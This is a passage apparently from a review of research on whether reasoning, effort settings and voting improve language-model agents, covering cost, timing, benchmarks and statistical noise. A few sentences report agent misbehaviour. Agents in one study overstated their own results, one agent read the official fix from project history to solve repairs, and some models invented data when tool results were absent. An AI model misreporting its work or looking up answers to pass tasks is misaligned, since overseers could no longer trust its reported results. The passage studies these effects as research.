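The overthinking score was also useful for choosing among attempts. OpenAI's o1 repaired 21.0% of faults at low reasoning effort, for $400. Choosing the low-effort attempt with the lowest score raised this to 27.3% with two attempts per fault, for $800, and to 30.3% with three, for $1,200. A single attempt at high effort repaired 29.1% and cost $1,400. The $800 and $1,200 figures are exact multiples of $400, so they seem to leave out the cost of scoring with Claude.

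### A cause or a warning sign?

The correlation across models is weak evidence that overthinking causes failure. Smaller models had higher overthinking scores, but they are worse at repairing software anyway. The definition of overthinking also accounts for part of the correlation, because it includes giving up without testing a repair, and an agent that does this will usually fail however much it thought beforehand.

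Choosing among attempts is a better test because it compares attempts by the same model on the same fault, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the gain. But an attempt may go wrong for another reason, such as an early misreading of the code, and the agent may then plan in circles or give up. The score would still identify the bad attempt, even though less thinking wouldn't have prevented the failure.

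When the researchers raised o1's reasoning effort from low to high, it repaired more faults and its average overthinking score fell from 2.8 to 2.4, contrary to the simple version of their argument. Changing the interface had a larger effect. When o1 could call tools through a built-in format instead of writing its commands as ordinary text, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. The interface may have caused many of the failures and much of the overthinking. The score therefore seems to be a good warning sign, but it is a poor measure of whether an agent has reasoned for too long.

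Zhou and colleagues found a clearer case of reasoning taking the place of observation. In a test of software tool use, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 16%, while three models without built-in reasoning scored between 83% and 89%. The two low scorers tended to make up data when they had no real tool results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a reasoning model, scored 86%, so not all reasoning models have this problem.

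### Spending tokens on more actions

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, compared ways of spending extra tokens on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. They used Gemma 3 12B on 62 tasks, with a limit of 30 actions per task. The agent succeeded 14.8% of the time when it only acted and 23.8% when it wrote a short reasoning trace before each action.

They then tried three extensions. In the first, they told the model to wait and think again before each action, up to four times. In the second, they used action-level voting with three, five or seven samples. In the third, they left the individual steps unchanged, but when the agent announced that it had finished, they asked it to reconsider and let it continue browsing.

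Asking the agent to reconsider raised success to at least 28%. Longer traces levelled off at around 26%, and voting improved success the least while using the most tokens. The researchers compared success at similar token totals, so extra computation doesn't explain why the agents that kept browsing did better. Those agents took more actions, however, which would matter if each action took a long time or couldn't be undone. The difference between 23.8% and 28% is only about three tasks.

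Shen and colleagues explain the result by arguing that an action can bring in new information, while a longer trace only rearranges what the agent already has. One of their examples doesn't fit this explanation well. The agent had to change an address, found the right address on display and reported that it had finished. When asked to reconsider, it realized it still had to make the change. It already had all the information it needed, so a prompt at the right moment may have helped as much as the extra browsing.

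Asking too many times could also confuse the agent into replacing a correct answer, and forcing agents to continue in General AgentBench had a similar effect. Training worked better than prompting. Reinforcement learning that gradually raised the number of actions the agent could take improved success by 8% on WebArena and 9% on another set of web tasks.

### Deadlines and slow tools

Tokens are a poor measure of time when an agent has to wait for its tools. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time for a task of N steps as

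T = Σᵢ (gᵢ + dᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

where gᵢ is the time the model spends writing at step i and dᵢ is the time the tool takes to respond. Suppose an agent has ten minutes. If the tool responds instantly, a model that writes for two seconds per step can take 300 steps, and one that writes for six seconds can take only 100. If the tool takes 50 seconds, they can take 11 steps and 10. Thinking for longer costs the agent many actions when tools are fast and almost none when they are slow.

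Ma and colleagues tested this in four text adventure games with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, adding a delay of 0, 2, 10 or 50 seconds to each action. The game did not advance until the agent acted, but the time still counted toward the deadline. With no delay and a limit of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8B model beat the 14B and 32B models at the game *Detective*. With 50-second delays, the 32B model did best at all four games. Models smaller than 8B did worse than larger ones at every delay, because their speed couldn't make up for their poor choices. The experiment varied model size, not trace length, but a longer trace involves the same tradeoff between the speed and quality of each action.

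Most models don't adjust their reasoning to the time available. In one study, researchers gave models three quarters of their usual time on fixed questions and a timer they could check. Qwen3-8B finished only 30% of its competition mathematics problems on time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 finished 33% even though it checked the timer on every problem. Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces were about the same length whatever the limit. After reinforcement learning that gave no reward for late answers, it finished 53% on time, and its accuracy rose from 27% to 33%.

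### A good plan for an old position

In a dynamic environment, a slow agent can fail the task as well as lose turns. Suppose the snake in the video game Snake is heading right, with four free squares before a wall, and moves one square for every 8,000 tokens the model writes. If the model hasn't chosen an action in time, the snake keeps going in the same direction. Without reasoning, the model steers toward the nearest food and traps itself a few moves later. With reasoning, it finds a safe route to different food, going two squares right and then up through a gap. But the reasoning takes 24,000 tokens, and by then the snake has moved three squares. Only one free square is left, so the second move of the plan runs the snake into the wall. The same plan would have worked if the snake moved one square for every 32,000 tokens.

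Wen and colleagues recorded a similar failure. DeepSeek-R1 correctly predicted that going for the nearest food would end in a collision, but it was still analyzing the position from two steps earlier.

They measured such failures in Snake, *Freeway* (the player crosses lanes of traffic) and *Overcooked* (two cooks share a kitchen). Each game advances after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the agent has acted. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.2's scores, from 0 to 1, on the hardest levels. With thinking off, the model chose one move at a time and always answered within the limit. With thinking on, it planned several moves at once.

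| Thinking | Tokens per step of the game | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Any | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| On | 32,000 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| On | 16,000 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| On | 8,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| On | 4,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Reasoning nearly tripled the score in the slowest version of Snake but barely helped when the game ran four times as fast. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 at a token limit didn't solve the problem. It usually hadn't chosen a move by then, and it did worse than a model without built-in reasoning.

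Another agent combined the two approaches. One copy of the model plans continuously, while another reads the unfinished plan and the latest position just before each step and picks a move. At 8,000 tokens per step, this agent scored 0.64 in Freeway, 0.35 in Snake and 0.66 in Overcooked, ahead of both single agents. At 4,000 tokens, its advantage over the agent without thinking disappeared in Freeway and Snake, and it scored lower in Overcooked.

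The researchers repeated the test with a real clock and got the same ranking. Even with 350 seconds per step, the thinking agent still scored zero in Freeway and Overcooked. That pace is very slow by human standards, although faster hardware would allow more reasoning in the same time.

### Learning to think against the clock

The model in that experiment had not been trained for environments that change while it reasons. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained Qwen3-4B for such environments, using versions of Snake and *Frogger*, another game about crossing a road. They started with a slow game and gradually sped it up. They also inserted each new position into the model's context while it was still writing, so that it could revise its reasoning before finishing.

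They compared this with training in a game that waits and training in which the program forces a move before each update. The table shows how attempts ended on a Frogger task that none of the models had trained on. In the fastest version, the game advanced every 50 tokens.

| Training | Won at 400 tokens (%) | Won at 50 tokens (%) | Hit before acting, at 50 tokens (%) | Wrong move, at 50 tokens (%) |
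|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits | 49.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Forced move before each update | 97.2 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 75.8 |
| Game speeds up, with new positions added | 94.6 | 69.3 | 19.0 | 11.7 |

The model from the version of the game that waits for each move never made a wrong move, but a car always hit it before it could act. Forcing it to move prevented this failure but led to bad decisions. The new method reduced both problems.

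Schneider and colleagues also trained a version that gave only actions. The new method matched or beat it at every speed they tested, by an average of 33% on familiar tasks. The action-only version also lost more on new tasks. Reasoning can therefore be worthwhile even under heavy time pressure if a model has learned when to stop. However, the evidence comes from one small model and two simple games, and the method needs an environment that trainers can slow down.

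### One model on a simulated phone

Games exaggerate the importance of speed. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with email, a calendar, shopping and other apps, where messages arrive and events happen while the agent is working. In a typical timed task, the agent asks colleagues who should order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The table shows GPT-5's success rates in percent at three levels of reasoning effort.

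| Type of task | Minimal | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a series of changes | 31.9 | 52.7 | 69.2 |
| Finding information | 26.2 | 64.2 | 79.6 |
| Handling unclear or impossible requests | 20.6 | 39.6 | 51.9 |
| Adapting to new events | 19.2 | 30.2 | 40.4 |
| Coping with tool failures and distractions | 13.1 | 28.3 | 35.4 |
| Working through other agents | 11.5 | 24.6 | 17.9 |
| Acting on time | 5.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

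Each increase in reasoning helped on five of the seven task types. One of the five was adapting to new events, so a changing environment doesn't by itself make reasoning a handicap. On the timed tasks, the success rate fell to zero.

The researchers tested whether the delay caused the failures by rerunning the timed tasks with every action taking one simulated second, however long the model had spent on it. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind the test, explains that this separates the quality of the decisions from the speed of the model. GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0% to 34.4%. About a third of the tasks had therefore failed only because the model was slow, while the rest still failed because of wrong decisions. *GPTNT* (2026) builds the same comparison into a bomb-defusal game, where the clock can run or stop while the models write.

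Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better with thinking on than off, both overall (37.8% vs. 34.8%) and on timed tasks (8.5% vs. 8.1%). With thinking on, it wrote more at each step but took fewer steps. All these comparisons limit agents to 200 steps per task and 16,000 tokens per turn, but don't hold total tokens or time equal.

### Turning up the effort in newer agents

Comparisons on untimed tasks give mixed results, with some very large gains. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested three Claude models with no reasoning and with high reasoning, and o4-mini at low and high effort. More reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Zhou and colleagues found that removing written thoughts raised three of four models' scores on HotpotQA, but the test had 55 questions and most of the changes amounted to one or two answers.

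Newer models have gained more from extra reasoning. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents have to work out how to use scrambled tools, with a limit of 100 actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of its 20 episodes at low reasoning effort and all of them at high effort. When the tools also drifted over time, its completion rate rose from 10% to 90%. At high effort it used more tokens in total because it solved more tasks, but tokens per solved task hardly changed. More reasoning reduced failed searches, which may have offset the longer traces.

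*SWE-Test* (2026) directly compares tasks with and without feedback. The agent tries to find security flaws by predicting inputs to a program. Out of 60 trials with feedback, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 15 at low effort and 23 at high effort. Without feedback, it succeeded in 4 at low effort and 11 at high effort. High effort added 8 successes with feedback and 7 without, so feedback didn't make the extra reasoning redundant.

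Higher effort can also narrow an agent's attention. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that raising only the effort setting increased the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Kimi's success rate fell from 52% to 27% on tasks where the shared workspace contains a problem that nobody has asked the agent to solve. It wrote 26% more tokens but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, so it read less of the workspace that contained the problem. This is close to what Cuadron and colleagues meant by overthinking.

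In other agents, more reasoning leads to more actions. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at several effort levels with the same tasks, prompts and agent software, and let the agents use as many tokens and steps as they needed. On software repairs that GPT-5.6-sol completed at every level, it averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at the highest, partly because it checked its work more. Turning reasoning off could also lengthen the work. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls and cost more than four times as much as at low effort, where it needed 5.4.

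Models usually solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but they rarely solved every task they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next level up, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved at high effort. Each task ran only once per level, and in a check with repeated runs, such losses occurred about as often as chance would produce them.

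Part of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from finding the answer rather than from better reasoning. In one set of software repairs, the project's history contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77% to 59%.

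The extra effort doesn't necessarily make agents better judges of their own work. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) analyzed 140 runs in which agents built statistical models. The benefit of more effort depended on how quality was measured, and the clearest effect was on the resources used. Agents often reported better results than they had achieved, and there was no sign that more effort reduced this overstatement.

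Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an outside check finds that the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0% to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5% compared with always using the highest effort. The comparison favors this approach because it allows a second attempt, while the high-effort baseline gets only one. The approach also needs a reliable check and a task that the agent can safely restart.

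## How rarely the methods are tested on agents, and why

Most language-model agents now write some chain-of-thought reasoning between actions, but experiments that show what the reasoning contributes are less common. They have to run the same agent with and without reasoning, keeping the tools, tasks and other instructions the same. Shen and colleagues observe that most research on multi-step agents simply adds chain-of-thought to the system.

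Other parts of the setup can change scores a lot. When Li and colleagues gave agents all 301 tools instead of only those meant for the task, GPT-5's average score fell from 60.9% to 47.1%. Anyone comparing two papers with different toolsets could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of reasoning.

### What the surveys count

*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 methods that use extra computation when a model answers, and the types of task each was for. Mathematics is listed for 25 of them and agents for one, which combines training with beam search and doesn't use voting. Four of the survey's 59 benchmarks are in the "agentic" category, including WebShop and WebArena. SWE-bench is in the "code" category, although agents usually attempt it. Even so, according to the survey's practical guide, extra computation helps with "almost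 any task".

The word "agent" can also be misleading. The survey's section on agents describes a study of voting in "multi-agent" systems, but the study's tests included GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval, which are all sets of fixed questions.

*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, refers to "numerous approaches" that use extra computation to improve each of an agent's decisions. This is evidence that developers use such methods, but they can add one to an agent without measuring its effect.

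The most useful list is a more recent one in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares 11 earlier controlled studies. Eight included mathematics and only two included agents. These two were the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which varied reasoning effort, and Li and colleagues' General AgentBench, which included voting on whole attempts. The list is incomplete, omitting Shen and colleagues' experiment on WebArena, for example, and Yang, Li and colleagues compiled it to show the gap that their own study would fill.

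None of these surveys counts how many studies remove an agent's reasoning and keep everything else the same, or how many have an agent vote on its actions. Sprague and colleagues' count of 1,218 comparisons doesn't provide these numbers either, because their rules excluded most agents. The claim that such tests are rare is therefore a judgement based on individual papers.

The claim that these methods are rarely tested on agents is now only partly true for written reasoning. At least six teams have compared agents that reason with agents that only act, in settings that include ALFWorld, WebShop, WebArena and the file-sorting task. Several others have varied reasoning effort. The claim is more accurate for voting. Yao and colleagues didn't try voting in either of ReAct's interactive environments, and there are only three clear tests of majority voting on each action in such environments, one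 in ALFWorld and two on web tasks. Shen and colleagues' experiment is unusual because it covers acting without reasoning, acting with reasoning, and voting on the same tasks.

Researchers may run few of these tests because they are expensive, the results are noisy, access to models is limited and reporting is poor. These problems are mostly practical. Another possible reason is that an agent's actions change its situation, which would make testing difficult even with unlimited funding.

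### What a vote costs an agent

Forty samples of a 500-token question require the model to read 20,000 tokens. An agent has to read its whole history again at every step. If the history grows by g tokens per step, an agent that takes N steps and samples m candidates at each one reads

tokens read = m·g·N(N + 1)/2

With 20 steps and 1,000 new tokens per step, the agent would read 210,000 tokens in total with one sample per step and 8.4 million with 40. The total grows with the square of the number of steps. According to *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, a task on a computer desktop may take hundreds of steps. At 200 steps, the agent would read 20.1 million tokens with one sample per step and 804 million with 40.

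Caching lowers the cost. As a model reads a prompt, it calculates a set of numbers for each token, and the server can store these and reuse them for any later prompt that starts with the same text. All 40 samples at a step share the same prompt, and the next step's prompt begins with the previous one. The model therefore has to process only 20,000 prompt tokens from scratch over the 20-step task, however many samples it draws at each step.

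Providers usually charge a discounted price for reading stored tokens. Yang and colleagues list Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The table shows what the 20-step task would cost if stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price and each response were 200 tokens long.

| Method | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| One sample per step | $0.92 | $0.24 |
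| 40 samples per step | $36.80 | $6.63 |
| 40 separate attempts | $36.80 | $9.44 |

Caching saves less on separate attempts because their histories soon diverge. It also doesn't reduce the cost of the text the model writes. If each response included 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the 40 samples per step would add $80 in output costs.

The compute required helps explain why tests of voting on agents are small. Shen and colleagues stopped at seven samples per step because the compute multiplies with the number of steps and the gains were already shrinking. But compute is a poor explanation for the lack of tests on agents that write no reasoning, because they usually need less of it.

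Simhadri (2026) found in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* that voting on whole attempts is also expensive. The agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, could search Wikipedia for HotpotQA and FEVER questions and use a calculator for GSM8K. Simhadri compared a single ReAct attempt with two ways of using three attempts. One took a majority vote, and the other, which the paper calls self-consistency, had the model read all three attempts and write a final answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three repetitions.

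| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K | Tokens compared with one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 38.3 | 62.2 | 75.7 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 44.4 | 63.3 | 79.2 | 3.0 to 3.1 times |
| Model combines three attempts | 42.8 | 66.7 | 87.7 | 3.8 to 4.3 times |

Simhadri concludes that repeated attempts are more worthwhile when the difficulty lies in reasoning than when it lies in using tools, because repeated searches tend to find the same evidence and lead to the same errors. The results for the combining method fit this explanation. Majority voting doesn't fit it, because its largest gain was on HotpotQA, but that gain is uncertain because scores varied by several points between repetitions.

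The 12-point gain on GSM8K may also have little to do with sampling, since having the model check and revise a single attempt raised accuracy by 10.2 points while using only 28% more tokens. The questions in all three sets have short final answers, and Simhadri leaves long interactive tasks to future work.

### Accuracy without the bill

Simhadri writes that methods for improving tool-using agents are "almost universally evaluated by accuracy alone". Even studies that set out to measure the value of extra computation often don't count all of it. Of the 11 such studies that Yang and colleagues list, five used a model to choose among answers but didn't count those calls toward the budget. Two counted them, and four made no such calls. Only two of the 11 reported costs in dollars.

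Including cost can reverse a conclusion about whether voting is worthwhile. On 60 hard mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one answer and 50 with a vote among three. The vote cost 14.4 cents per problem, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with a single answer for 10.3 cents. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, the vote would have cost 7.2 cents, making it a reasonable choice for someone on a tight budget.

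Some scores also depend on information that a real user wouldn't have. One of Simhadri's methods, Reflexion, has the agent criticize a failed attempt and try again, up to seven times. It reached 78.4% on FEVER, the highest score of any method on those questions, but the program stopped the retries as soon as an answer matched the official one. Without that answer, the agent might have continued and replaced a correct response with a wrong one. Simhadri acknowledges this and expects lower accuracy and higher costs in real use.

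Researchers could improve their reporting with little effort, since the software that runs an agent can record how many tokens it uses. This would make existing experiments easier to compare, though it wouldn't produce new ones.

### How many runs a small effect needs

The same agent can get noticeably different scores on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model in two agent programs and at two temperatures, and repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one combination, Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%.

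Setting the temperature to zero didn't solve the problem, because small rounding differences can change which token ranks highest. These differences depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased the next sentence differently. One run then searched a single file, while the other searched the whole directory. The first put its new code in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

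To work out how many runs a comparison needs, let σ be the standard deviation of an agent's score from run to run and δ the difference that the researchers want to detect. The standard formula for comparing two averages is

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

where n is the number of runs for each agent. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table shows the results that Bjarnason and colleagues give for the smallest, median and largest σ in their experiment.

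| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most papers run each agent only once per task. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), comparisons of agent systems commonly report improvements of 2 to 3 points, which are small enough to be chance variation between single runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) notes that the same problem earlier made reported progress in deep reinforcement learning hard to interpret.

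With fewer tasks, it takes more runs to detect the same difference. If scores on Shen and colleagues' 62 web tasks vary between runs in the same way as scores on SWE-bench, their standard deviation would be about 4.3 points, compared with 1.5 on SWE-bench. Detecting the 9-point benefit they found from reasoning would then take about four runs per agent, and they did three. Detecting the further gain of about 4 points from asking the agent to reconsider would take about 17 runs. Extra runs can't show whether a result would hold on other tasks.

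Noisy results require repeated runs, and taking several samples at each step makes every run use more tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens for 120 runs, or about 213 million per run. Detecting a 2-point difference between two ordinary agents would take nine runs of each and 3.8 billion tokens. If one of the agents took ten samples at every step, and so used ten times as many tokens, the total would rise to 21 billion, nearly as much as the whole original study.

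Noise is therefore a good explanation for the shortage of reliable results on voting, where gains on web tasks have often been only a few points. It doesn't explain a shortage of tests on reasoning, because some effects of reasoning are large, as in Mouseli and Moayedi's file-sorting task.

A difference in temperature can distort a test of voting. In one of the agent programs, a model called DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4% of problems at a temperature of zero and 31.4% at a temperature of one. Voting needs varied samples, so a researcher might compare a single run at zero with a vote at the higher temperature. With this model, the vote could appear to add 11 percentage points even if it contributed nothing. A fair comparison would use the same temperature for both.

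### Models that always reason

Researchers who can't turn off a model's reasoning can only compare more reasoning with less. That comparison can't show how the model would act without reasoning, because even the lowest setting may include the few steps that matter most. If the developer also hides the full traces, researchers can't repeat Mouseli and Moayedi's test, which replaced one trace with another to see whether the agent's action changed.

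The most precise evidence about how reasoning affects actions therefore comes from small open models, which are much weaker than those companies are likely to trust with long tasks. Developers of stronger models could address this by giving researchers versions with reasoning disabled. The results might still be hard to interpret, because a model trained to reason before acting may do unusually badly when it can't.

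Access matters less for voting, because anyone who can send a model the same prompt several times can count its answers, even if the reasoning is hidden.

### Agents in different situations

Suppose one traveller reasons before boarding a train and another doesn't. If the first goes inland and the second takes the coastal line, they make their next decisions at different stations. An observer can still see which of them reaches the seaside town by noon, but can't compare their second decisions to tell whether reasoning helped with that step.

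Agent runs also diverge, usually very early. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the first difference between two runs typically came within the first 1% of the trajectory. Researchers can still compare final success rates if the agents start from the same point, but measures of what happens along the way can mislead them. For example, an agent may break fewer rules only because it gets stuck before reaching the hard part.

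Mouseli and Moayedi avoided this problem by saving the prompt at 400 decisions per model and having the model repeat each decision under different conditions. When only past commands stayed in the prompt, new reasoning cut attempts on locked files from 21 to 2 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Because the situations were identical, the difference can't be due to one agent having reached easier situations.

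When Qwen3.5-9B did no new reasoning but its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt, it made only five attempts on locked files, about as few as when it reasoned afresh with only past commands in the prompt. But the method also showed a difference that the number of violations alone would have hidden: the model moved only 24 unlocked log files, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh, so it was mostly avoiding mistakes by doing less.

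Tests on saved decisions also have limits. These decisions came from agents that had reasoned at every step, and an agent that never reasons might rarely reach the same situations. A better choice at one moment also doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task. Researchers need to compare single decisions from the same point and also follow each agent to the end.

Voting is also hard to test on agents because an agent can carry out only one of the candidate actions, so researchers don't learn whether another would have worked better. In mathematics, they can check every answer, including those that lost the vote, and see whether the model failed to produce the right answer or produced it but didn't select it.

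Yang and colleagues had to give up this distinction when they tested agents on 160 tasks in simulated apps and 30 command-line tasks. Each model drafted two or four plans, then chose one and carried out only that one. The model's choice is not a majority vote, but it shows the difficulty. On the app tasks, drafting two plans lowered the average success rate of five inexpensive models by 4.2 points, and drafting four lowered it by 4.6. Much of the loss came before any plan could be tried. MiniMax M2.5 failed at a planning stage in as many as 159 of the 160 tasks, often because a plan was missing or the choice was in the wrong format. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which did best on these tasks, went from 78 successes to 82 with two plans, but that difference could be chance.

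The researchers never restarted a task to try the rejected plans, so they can't tell whether the models chose well. They could have done this in these tests with extra runs, but not with an agent working in someone's real email account.
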